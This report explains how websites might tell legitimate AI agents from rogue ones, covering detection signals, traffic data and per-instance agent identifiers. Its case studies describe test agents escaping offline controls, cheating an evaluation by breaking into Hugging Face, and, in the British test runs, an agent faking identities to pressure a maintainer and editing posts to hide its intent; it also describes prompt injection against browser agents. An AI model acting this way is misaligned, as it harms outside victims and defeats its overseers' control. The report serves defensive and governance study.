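# Telling legitimate AI agents from rogue ones online

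## Legitimate, rogue and undeclared agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions itself, such as opening web pages, filling in forms, sending messages or running code. A person might ask one to find a cheap flight to Lisbon and book it, and the agent would search, compare the results and pay. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their user, and from conventional programs, which need exact instructions. An agent also deals with the outside world, such as the airline's website, and can work out the steps from a loose request.

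There is no fixed rule for how much independence a system needs to count as an agent; it is a matter of convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and set four conditions for inclusion. A product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps (in practice, make at least three tool calls on its own), be able to change something outside the conversation, and handle more than one narrow kind of task. A crawler, a program that copies web pages for a search engine or for training an AI model, would not meet these conditions, although the industry's traffic figures often count crawlers as agents.

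The agents that matter most to websites are those that use a browser. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) describes how they work. The software around the model passes it the current page as underlying code, a screenshot, or both. The model outputs a command, such as a click on a particular button, and the software carries it out in a real browser. The page changes, and the cycle begins again. The website receives a series of ordinary page requests and clicks.

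Several parties are involved in those clicks. The user wants the flight. The operator deploys the agent and controls its instructions and tools. The model provider hosts the AI model that the agent calls at each step, and holds the account and the logs for those calls. One company may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by both operating ChatGPT Agent and supplying its model. Other products divide control further. HubSpot, a business software company, offers agents that run on OpenAI's models and that its customers configure for themselves. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither HubSpot nor the customer can fully see what the other has contributed. Someone who runs an open-source agent on a laptop is both user and operator.

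An agent's user knows the request, its operator knows the instructions, and the model provider has a record of what the model read and wrote. The website has to decide whether to let the agent in, but it has the least information.

### Four questions in one

Suppose the staff of an online shop want to know whether a visitor is a legitimate agent. They are really asking four things:

1. Is this visitor software?
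2. Who runs it?
3. What did that person or organisation allow it to do?
4. Is it staying within that?

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A CAPTCHA, such as a puzzle in which visitors pick out traffic lights, addresses only the first, and agents can now often solve it. Chan and colleagues describe separate infrastructure for the second and third. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper, though the link need not be public. Certification would attest to facts about the agent, such as which tools it can reach and how much autonomy it has. They also argue for examining each running copy, or instance, because two copies of the same product can have different users and behave differently.

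The fourth question is the hardest because the answer can change while the agent is running. A user's permission does not guarantee what the agent will do five minutes later, after it has read a few web pages. *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) presents the conclusions of a closed workshop of lawyers, former officials and technologists. The participants disagreed about how fast agents are developing but agreed that the ability to identify "who is acting, on whose behalf, and with what intent" remains very limited.

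In this report, an agent is legitimate if it acts for a lawful purpose and within the authority its user or operator gave it. Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity disagree about whether the website must also consent. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, a Perplexity browser that can act for its user, because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity's general position is that an assistant fetching pages for someone works "just like a human assistant", and that rules written for crawlers therefore do not apply to it.

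### How an agent goes rogue

A rogue agent acts outside its authority or serves a malicious operator. A recent case is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent can become rogue in three ways, which call for different defences.

An agent can depart from its instructions even when no one has bad intentions. For example, an employee tells an agent to free up space on a company server, and it deletes the backups. The operator is honest and the request is reasonable, so checking either would have found no problem.

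Someone else can also take control of an agent through the text it reads. A language model takes in its instructions and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, so a sentence planted on the page can work as a command. This is called prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers found that malicious page content could make Comet carry out commands, and that specially built web addresses could extract data from services the user had connected to it. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents in their index. A hijacked agent is hard for a website to recognise because it still has an honest user, a known operator and the right passwords.

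Some agents do exactly what their operators want, but the operators are criminals. Wang and colleagues list credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords on site after site), ticket scalping and large-scale copying of content among the malicious uses of such automation. The answer to the fourth question is reassuring for an agent like this because it never strays from its instructions, but the instructions themselves are malicious.

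Whether an agent identifies itself does not reliably show whether it is legitimate or rogue. Someone might use an open-source agent at home to renew library books. That agent is harmless but undeclared, because it looks like an ordinary browser to the library's website, with no sign that software is driving it. A well-known company's shopping agent might identify itself correctly on every request, yet send its user's address to a stranger after reading a doctored product review.

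Agents usually don't declare themselves. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of default disclosure for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, even advertise that it browses "like a human". Operators also have a practical reason not to declare an agent, since sites may block it. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, sent popular sites pairs of requests that differed only in the visitor's declared name, and 21% of the sites refused the request named ChatGPT-User but served the one named as an ordinary browser. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, raise an objection of principle, warning that if every bot must give its name, sites can block particular bots even when those bots act in the public interest. An agent's failure to declare itself is therefore rather weak evidence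 that it is rogue.

### What a website can see

Chen and colleagues sort the signals available to a website into four classes: the name a visitor declares, the network address it comes from, the technical fingerprint of its connection and browser, and its behaviour over time. Names and addresses are the easiest to check, and many sites check nothing else.

The declared name is the user-agent string, a line of text sent with every request. The program that fetches pages for ChatGPT, for example, sends a string containing "ChatGPT-User". A programmer can make any program send any string. DataDome, which sells protection against bots, reports in *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) that 16.4 million requests in February 2026 falsely carried the name of Meta-ExternalAgent, one of Meta's crawlers, and 7.9 million falsely claimed to be ChatGPT-User. It also found that almost 2.4% of requests under the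 name PerplexityBot were fake. DataDome's researchers sent such forged requests to about 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most served the page.

Agents without a distinctive name are a more serious problem for anyone trying to spot agents. Many browsing agents use a version of Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Chrome, so they send the same user-agent string as a very large number of people. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* that site owners can allow or block OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Amazon's bots individually by name, but those controls don't affect an agent that arrives in a regular browser.

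The same weakness affects robots.txt, the file in which a site owner lists the pages that particular crawlers should avoid. It addresses crawlers by name, and compliance is voluntary. *RFC 9309*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard that defines the file, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". Six of the 30 agents in the index come with a statement that their crawlers respect the file. Operators of agents that act for a particular user often take Perplexity's view and ignore the file.

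Network addresses are better evidence because a visitor cannot easily fake the address it connects from, since the website's reply goes back there. If an operator publishes the addresses its agents use, a site can check a claimed name against the list. But only seven of the 30 agents had both a stable user-agent string and a published list of addresses. The lists are also fragile. According to an IETF draft of April 2025, cloud companies reassign addresses, lists go out of date, there is no consistent way to find them, and some internet providers put many customers behind a single address.

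The method fails when an agent runs on the user's own computer, because the agent shares the household's connection and the website sees the same address whether the agent or its owner is browsing. Six of the 30 agents combine a local or residential connection with a Chrome-like string, and Wang and colleagues conclude that these two signals cannot distinguish such agents from people. Trusting home connections and blocking data centres would not help either. Muse, a personal agent that Meta made fully available in September 2026, runs in the cloud, and in a sample that Pogorelec reports, 99.3% of its requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A site with that rule would block Muse's users and admit a thief running an agent on a laptop. Malicious operators can also rent access to other people's home connections.

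Websites can still check a visitor's technical fingerprint, but agents in real browsers have largely the same one as human visitors. Behaviour such as typing and scrolling is a more promising signal. Another option is to give honest agents a name that nobody else can use.

Cryptography makes such a name possible. An operator generates a pair of linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and publishes the other (the public key). To sign a message, the operator's software puts the message and the private key through a formula that produces a short code, the digital signature. Anyone who has the public key can then check the code against the message. The check fails if a single character of the message has changed or if the code was made with a different private key. With keys of a modern length, nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. A valid signature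 therefore proves that someone holding the private key signed this exact message. It identifies the signer only if a trustworthy source connects the key to a company, and it doesn't show intent, since a hijacked agent goes on signing its requests as before. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 that signed its web requests in this way. The IETF is now developing a standard for the practice.

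### How much traffic comes from agents

Several companies that sit between websites and their visitors publish counts of automated traffic. Their totals differ because they see different parts of the web and count different things. Cloudflare, whose network serves more than 20% of the web, put bots at 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) uses Cloudflare data on all requests, including those for a page's images and scripts, and reports a bot share of 35.49% for the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. The security company Thales put bots at 53% of traffic in 2025, according to eWeek's *Bots Now Outnumber Humans Online as Chrome Becomes Their Top Disguise*.

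Very little of this traffic comes from agents in the sense used here. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, announces that "agent traffic crossed a historic threshold", but the figure it gives is for all non-human traffic. The same post reports that 52% of crawler requests are for AI training. Request counts are also a poor proxy for agents because a single question to a research agent can set off something like 20 searches, as Sandi Besen, an AI researcher at IBM, points out in IBM's *The web's top user?*.

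Counts that isolate agents show that their traffic is small but growing very fast. HUMAN Security, another bot-protection company, measured growth of 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold, in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026), summarizing the company's report, notes that these agents still made up a tiny percentage of the total. In the most recent figures, reported by Pogorelec, DataDome logged nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, but two Meta crawlers account for 49.7% of them. Agent-controlled browsers produced 58.2 million requests in September, up from 12.5 million in August. The September figure is still less than 1% of the quarter's monthly average for all "AI agent" requests.

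In DataDome's sample, 8.9% of Muse's requests went to pages for logging in, paying, opening an account, filling a shopping cart or submitting a form. Even a small number of such requests can matter, because a mistaken or malicious action on these pages can cost somebody money.

These agent counts are also likely to be too low. Osmonbekov explains that detection systems count traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern. An agent using ordinary Chrome on a home connection may do neither and so be counted as a person. Nobody knows how many agents are missed this way. Websites would benefit most from knowing the base rate, the share of agents that are rogue, but none of these companies' published data includes it. The closest figure is Thales's estimate that "bad bots" made up 40% of all traffic in 2025, but that covers all malicious automation, most of which may not use an AI model.

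## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face. The company noticed the intrusion, stopped it and worked out that AI agents were behind it, but could not tell whose they were. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software and had not told the agents to attack anyone outside the test. The two companies realised they were investigating the same event a week after the intrusion ended.

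The test, ExploitGym, is a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company meant the agents to work separately and offline, and ran them with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began leaving one another notes on an internal server. They got past the controls that kept them offline and went looking for help with the test on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

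### Dates and duration

The dates below come from OpenAI's report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and a fuller timeline Hugging Face published on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes that timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. All times are UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. |
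| 5–7 July | After a server outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over the server. It removes their access and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 9 July, 02:28 | The first of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later recovered. |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems, the ones that run its live service. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The last recovered action. |
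| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping its ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and find that it matches. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its detailed findings. |

Published accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), the agents roamed the internet for over four days before the incident, and one spent two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems before carrying out the 17,600 actions. The companies' statements show that these periods overlap. The recovered actions, including the agents' preparations on other people's servers, span about four and a half days, and the agents were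 inside Hugging Face for the last part of that time. OpenAI dates the first exposure of secrets from a Hugging Face production server to 04:38 on 11 July, a little under two and a half days before the final action. This matches the "roughly two and a half days" in Hugging Face's timeline, as reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* fit this reading. About 4,900 of the actions took place on 9 and 10 July, before the agents were inside, and 7,677 took place on 11 July. The total includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so the real number may be higher.

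According to OpenAI's August findings, the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for several internal services. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did a smaller part. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently connected with the test, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models.

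### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real security warnings from routine noise, and credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. However, according to noze's summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but the system did not rate them as serious enough and nobody connected them in time. The busiest days were a Saturday and a Sunday. Among other fixes, Hugging Face said it would page staff within minutes of a serious alert on any day.

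By 16 July, Hugging Face had correctly concluded that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, apparently built on security-research tools. The agents had carried out thousands of small actions from a succession of short-lived computing environments, most of which achieved nothing. When one channel stopped working, they switched to another.

Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The operator was OpenAI, which was running its own models and had reduced their safeguards itself.

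Most of the identifying details visible to Hugging Face belonged to other people. The agents worked from a server that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. They logged in with real Hugging Face users' tokens (strings of characters that a program presents in place of a password), which were already exposed on the public internet. They passed commands and results through ordinary public services, including Hugging Face's own public datasets. As noze points out, alarms based on a site's reputation don't go off for such services, because their reputations are excellent. Blocking the server, tokens or services would have harmed innocent people, and tracing them would have led investigators to the wrong person.

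Hugging Face's detailed knowledge of the attack came largely from the agents' own logs, which few websites could expect to obtain. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face staff retrieved some of these logs from the Modal customer's server, then matched them with records from the company's own systems.

The purpose of the attack was also unclear until the operator was known. The 16 July disclosure gave no motive. By 27 July, Hugging Face had OpenAI's explanation and interpreted the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

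The investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they were full of attack commands. Hugging Face complained that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. After the emergency, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a trusted-access programme for its cybersecurity models.

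### What OpenAI knew

OpenAI had the information that Hugging Face lacked. It both operated the agents and provided their models, and its logs included the models' written reasoning. Yet it failed to recognise how serious the activity was.

In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert of 27 June was for a port sweep, in which software tries many network connection points to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop. They had correctly identified the agents, the operator and the task, so better identification would not have helped.

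A second chance came on 5 July, when staff investigating the outage found that the agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. The staff closed the routes they knew about, and testing resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not grasp how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

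The agents' reasoning contained clearer warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces a passage in which an agent described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." OpenAI now uses automated monitors to read such reasoning, and estimates that they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was assessing its own system, however, and already knew what to look for. Such monitors can check whether an agent is staying within its task by reading its reasoning, which no website can access.

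### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public disclosure, as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had accessed its data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI had been running the intruder.

The alert of 19 July concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. While investigating it, OpenAI found that its agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, in an account belonging to a user of another company's service. OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July so that Hugging Face could cancel them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the story in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

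Hugging Face's investigators had also found two other matching details, the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. The server's name was the only visible clue to the true operator, but it would have been weak evidence alone. The agents had been working through other people's machines, so OpenAI could have been another victim. Agents had broken into its systems too, so in a sense it was.

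The companies could probably have made the connection sooner. Agents had posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on OpenAI's internal message board on 11 July. If Hugging Face had shared a protected list of the stolen credentials when the companies were in contact on 17 July, and OpenAI had searched its research systems for them, OpenAI would very likely have found a match. Two days after that contact, on 19 July, the agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets.

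The connection also depended on OpenAI's honesty. OpenAI reported the credentials, compared evidence and published the result, which a criminal operator would not have done.

### Would an identification scheme have helped?

Most schemes for identifying agents rely on lawful operators to label their agents. OpenAI is such an operator, and its ChatGPT Agent was already signing web requests at the end of 2025. But a company has little reason to prepare signatures, or identifiers for individual agents, for a test that it believes is cut off from the internet. Even if OpenAI had prepared them, the agents were sending their traffic through other people's servers, which could easily have dropped the labels.

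Hugging Face could have refused all unsigned automated requests. That might have slowed the agents, but it would also have shut out the many researchers who use ordinary scripts to download models and data. A public register of agent operators would have disrupted their work less, but it would have been no more useful in this case. The register would have listed OpenAI, but Hugging Face did not have an operator's name to look up.

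Better control of credentials looks more promising. The exposed tokens worked for anyone who had a copy. A service can instead tie a token to a secret that stays on its owner's device, so that a copied token is useless, or make the token expire quickly and restrict what it can do. Hugging Face's timeline recommends short-lived credentials. Such measures could have made the 14 user tokens that the agents found on 10 July useless, even if no one knew who the agents were. But they would not have solved everything, because once the agents were inside, they obtained material that Hugging Face used to sign its own tokens and forged a valid one.

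The closest fit for finding the operator is a canary, which is distinctive text that a site plants for an agent to read and that a model provider later finds in its logs. OpenAI had the relevant logs, but it would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' activity.

Because the operator was known, people could ask who was responsible. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. One reader replied that intent would be hard to prove. Another argued that the law would apply if Hugging Face had posted terms or a notice against unauthorised access.

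### The British test runs

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, had a similar experience while testing seven models on a cybersecurity challenge with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. Unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they are not 19 independent failures. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how often such behaviour would occur in other conditions.

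In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several false identities to pressure one of them into accepting the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

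Here the agents invented identities, whereas those in the Hugging Face case had borrowed them. The maintainer could learn almost nothing from a GitHub account about who, or what, was behind it. The accounts did not even correspond to individual agents, because one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them. Judging the code on its merits protected the maintainer without requiring knowledge of its author.

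AISI itself discovered the activity on 28 July, after three days, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff knew at once whose agents these were because the traffic was leaving AISI's own machines, and they ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI then told GitHub, which helped it notify the users the agent had dealt with.

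### Control incidents and the duty to report

In October 2026, the US national standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) gave events of this kind a name in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The document uses the term "super intelligence" (SI), but its definition of an SI agent would cover most of the agents described so far.

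The agencies define an SI control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The policies can be implicit, which matters for the British case because AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people.

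This definition is narrower than "rogue agent" as used here. It leaves out an agent that obeys a criminal and one that a stranger has hijacked through prompt injection. It does not require an outside victim, so the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal server in late June, two weeks before anyone at Hugging Face was affected, would probably count as a control incident. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

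A control incident originates in an AI system, while a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. In July, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face suffered a cybersecurity incident. The victim of an attack usually cannot tell whether a control incident caused it, because that depends on what the operator told its agents to do. On 16 July, the evidence available to Hugging Face was as consistent with a deliberate attack as with a control incident.

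Several of the ten recommended practices deal with this gap. Organisations that train or test highly capable agents should set up channels for outsiders to report control incidents and for affected parties to send information. They should also route any network access their agents need through a monitored gateway, which would give them a record to compare with such reports. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly. Hugging Face reported its intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who the operator was, and OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day the evidence matched.

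An inbound channel is useful only if the victim knows which company to contact or can send the same evidence to all the likely ones. The practices are also voluntary. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on securing the isolated environments used for model tests. NIST's bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed sharing incident information and dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work.

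## Identifiers for individual agents

Even if Hugging Face had known in July that its intruder came from OpenAI, it could not have told OpenAI which of its many running agents to stop. Several researchers have proposed giving each running agent its own identifier, so that a website could report a misbehaving agent and the operator could find and shut down that specific one.

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, developed the idea of agent identifiers in three papers with different co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) presents identifiers, along with monitoring and activity logs, as a way to find out where, how and by whom agents are used. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more detailed design. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) includes identifiers in a wider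 set of shared systems, alongside others such as certification and incident reporting. All three papers propose designs, and none reports a trial.

### Why each running copy needs its own

Chan and colleagues define an instance as one user together with one history of interaction, which is roughly a single chat session. If two people ask the same travel assistant to find a hotel, they use two instances of one system. One may have picked up a prompt injection from a review site while the other works as it should.

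An identifier for a model cannot distinguish between agents that run on it, so a booking site with a complaint about one agent has to block all of them or none. Accounts and API keys (strings that programs present to gain access to a service) are more specific, but each works at only one service. If a site revokes an agent's key, the agent can carry on elsewhere, and other sites cannot recognize it. Chan and colleagues compare agent identifiers to the numbers that an operating system gives to running programs, which let an administrator stop one program without switching off the machine.

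Deciding where one instance ends and another begins takes some judgement. Under the 2024 design, a saved session keeps its identifier when the user reopens it, because the earlier conversation still affects what the agent does. If the user has the agent redo an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to the original. Each identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, as in "travel-assistant-4:7f3a".

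### What it carries and who can read it

A website can't learn anything about an agent from "7f3a" alone, so the full ID would also contain, or link to, facts about the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* calls these facts an agent card. The card could describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It could also list the instance's goal, permissions and tools, record whether a person or another agent started the instance, and name the user and the companies involved. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests starting with much less: a system card (the developer's description of the system and its tests), a database of the system's incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that created this one or that it created.

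The operator, the company that runs the agent for its users, would issue the ID. The papers call this company the deployer. It is well placed to issue the ID because it already sees the agent's inputs and outputs. An outside auditor could add certificates.

A website would still have to trust the issuer, which might not keep its information up to date. Chan and colleagues point out that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the system card. Certificates can also attract untrustworthy applicants. The 2025 paper cites Benjamin Edelman's study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies. Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

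Websites and other agents would receive the ID when they dealt with the agent, while auditors and regulators could get it later from records. These parties would not all see the same facts. The operator might disclose the user's legal identity only to the authorities. It might also keep the agent's instructions private and tell a website only whether the instructions contained an attempt to defeat the model's safeguards.

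### Tracing a bad booking

Suppose a woman asks an AI travel assistant in March to book one hotel room in Porto for a weekend in May. The operator starts instance 7f3a of the agent and attaches a signed ID to each request the agent sends. The booking site checks the signature and stores the ID with the reservation. But while comparing hotels, the agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and reserves 40 rooms at a small hotel, payable on arrival. It does the same at hotels on two other booking sites.

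The first hotel becomes suspicious a few days later and complains. The booking site finds the same identifier on all 40 reservations, cancels them and refuses further requests from 7f3a. Other customers of the travel assistant can still book rooms. The site then reports the identifier to the operator named in the ID. When the other two sites also report it, the operator can see that one agent is causing trouble on all three sites.

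The operator looks up the ID 7f3a in its logs and finds the user's account, the request for a single room, and the page with the hidden instruction. It stops the instance, tells the user, and warns the booking sites about the page. The hotel does not learn the user's name from the ID, but a court could order the operator to disclose the name. The logs would also help the court decide who should pay for any loss, since they show that the user asked for only one room.

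The tracing starts only after the harm has begun. Each of the 40 requests carried a valid ID, so checking IDs would not have stopped the bookings. Tracing also works only if the operator responds and still has the logs. Chan and colleagues found that some cloud companies offered business customers a "no-logging" service, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. If the hotel had noticed nothing until the guests failed to arrive in May, an operator using such a service might have had no logs left to search.

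### Copied, stolen and borrowed identifiers

If the ID were plain text, a criminal could copy "7f3a" from a leaked log and attach it to another agent, and the woman in the example would take the blame. Chan and colleagues consider three attacks of this kind. In one, an attacker alters an ID on its way to the website, which the encryption used by ordinary secure websites already prevents. In another, an attacker invents an ID and pretends that a known operator issued it, which a digital signature would reveal.

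Attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent is harder to prevent, because the signature on the ID is valid. The operator has to tie the ID to each message the agent sends. For example, it could sign the ID and a booking request together, so that the signature fails if someone moves the ID to a different request.

That protection fails if someone steals the private key. Users can also lend agents that carry their ID to other people or pass on what the agents buy, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a teenager. Chan and colleagues warn investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence, because an innocent user may lack the expertise to show that the system has failed.

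### Agents that create other agents

*IDs for AI Systems* describes a scenario in which a user's agent creates several others, possibly through different companies, to make scam phone calls. Each new agent's ID links back to the original. The telephone company stores the ID with its record of each call, and after victims complain, the police follow the links to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues say the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so the IDs would mainly save time.

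The links are also easy to break. A user can copy the contents of one session into a new one by hand, and the operator will see no connection. An operator could search for such copies by comparing everything a user enters, but Chan and colleagues consider this so invasive that it should be reserved for high-stakes uses. A scammer could also choose a company that does not issue IDs.

Parent-and-child links would also have left out much of what happened in the OpenAI case. The agents shared a message board, so an agent could act on advice from agents other than the one that created it. Investigators needed the board's contents as well as a list of which agent started which to reconstruct the attack.

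### Risks to honest users

An identifier that helps a website recognise an agent can also help an attacker. Chan and colleagues describe how leaked activity records could show which agents are worth attacking and which services they use most. An attacker could then plant prompt injections on those services for the agents to encounter. Advertisers and political campaigns could also track a long-running agent from site to site, as they track people with cookies, and try to influence what it buys or recommends.

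An identifier can threaten a user's privacy even if it doesn't contain their name. The times and details in an incident report may be enough to identify the user. The operator also holds a database linking identifiers to accounts, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. Once websites can attach a history to an agent, they may also rank its users and turn some away unfairly.

Changing identifiers often would make tracking harder, but it would also erase the history that makes an identifier useful for judging an agent. A new identifier for every session suits an agent that books one hotel room, but is less suitable for one that manages somebody's investments for a year, because a bank would want to know about earlier incidents.

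### Why a malicious operator would not join

Someone planning a fraud has no reason to give their agent a traceable identifier. They can download an open-weight model and run an agent without an identifier on a private computer. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary standards "might not provide visibility into malicious use".

The main proposal is to make agents without identifiers less useful. A bank could require an ID before letting an agent make a large transfer, and a telephone company could require one before letting an agent make calls. Governments could require such checks for the most consequential services. Cloud companies could ask customers who run very large numbers of agents to show that they use identifiers.

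Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with agent IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, rather than use on every website. They would still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on how many requests those agents can make. For people who run their own agents, they suggest a free ID service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically issues the certificates behind secure websites. This would help hobbyists keep their access, but a criminal could presumably get an ID from it too.

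These measures work best when a service can tell that its visitor is an agent. In 2024 there was some reason to expect agents to reveal this, because they were poor at using ordinary web pages and worked better through plugins, which are software connections built for them and can require an ID. Agents can now use sites through a regular browser, so they need plugins less. Chan and colleagues proposed CAPTCHAs as a stopgap, but agents can often solve those too. A bank can avoid the problem by checking the identity of everyone who makes a large transfer, whether or not software is involved. Most websites would drive away visitors if they did the same.

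Honest operators may hesitate too, because an ID has little value until many websites recognise it. Chan and colleagues add that competing companies might issue incompatible IDs, and that a flawed system could be very hard to replace once everyone depended on it. They cite the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks. It accepts route announcements without verifying them, and in 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took the site down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the protocol.

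### Identifiers without an issuer

Chan's design leaves open how people who run their own agents would obtain IDs. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a scheme that needs no issuing company. It uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), a format standardised by the World Wide Web Consortium. An agent's owner generates a pair of keys and derives the identifier from the public one, without asking anyone's permission. Others can look up the public key in a shared public record, usually a blockchain. To check the agent, a website sends it a new message to sign.

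Ramil and colleagues argue that a central issuer is poorly suited to agents that people can copy and delete within moments, on platforms that do not trust one another. They agree with Chan that identifying the model is not enough. A model's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, is the same for every agent built from the same release, so it can identify the release but not the individual agent.

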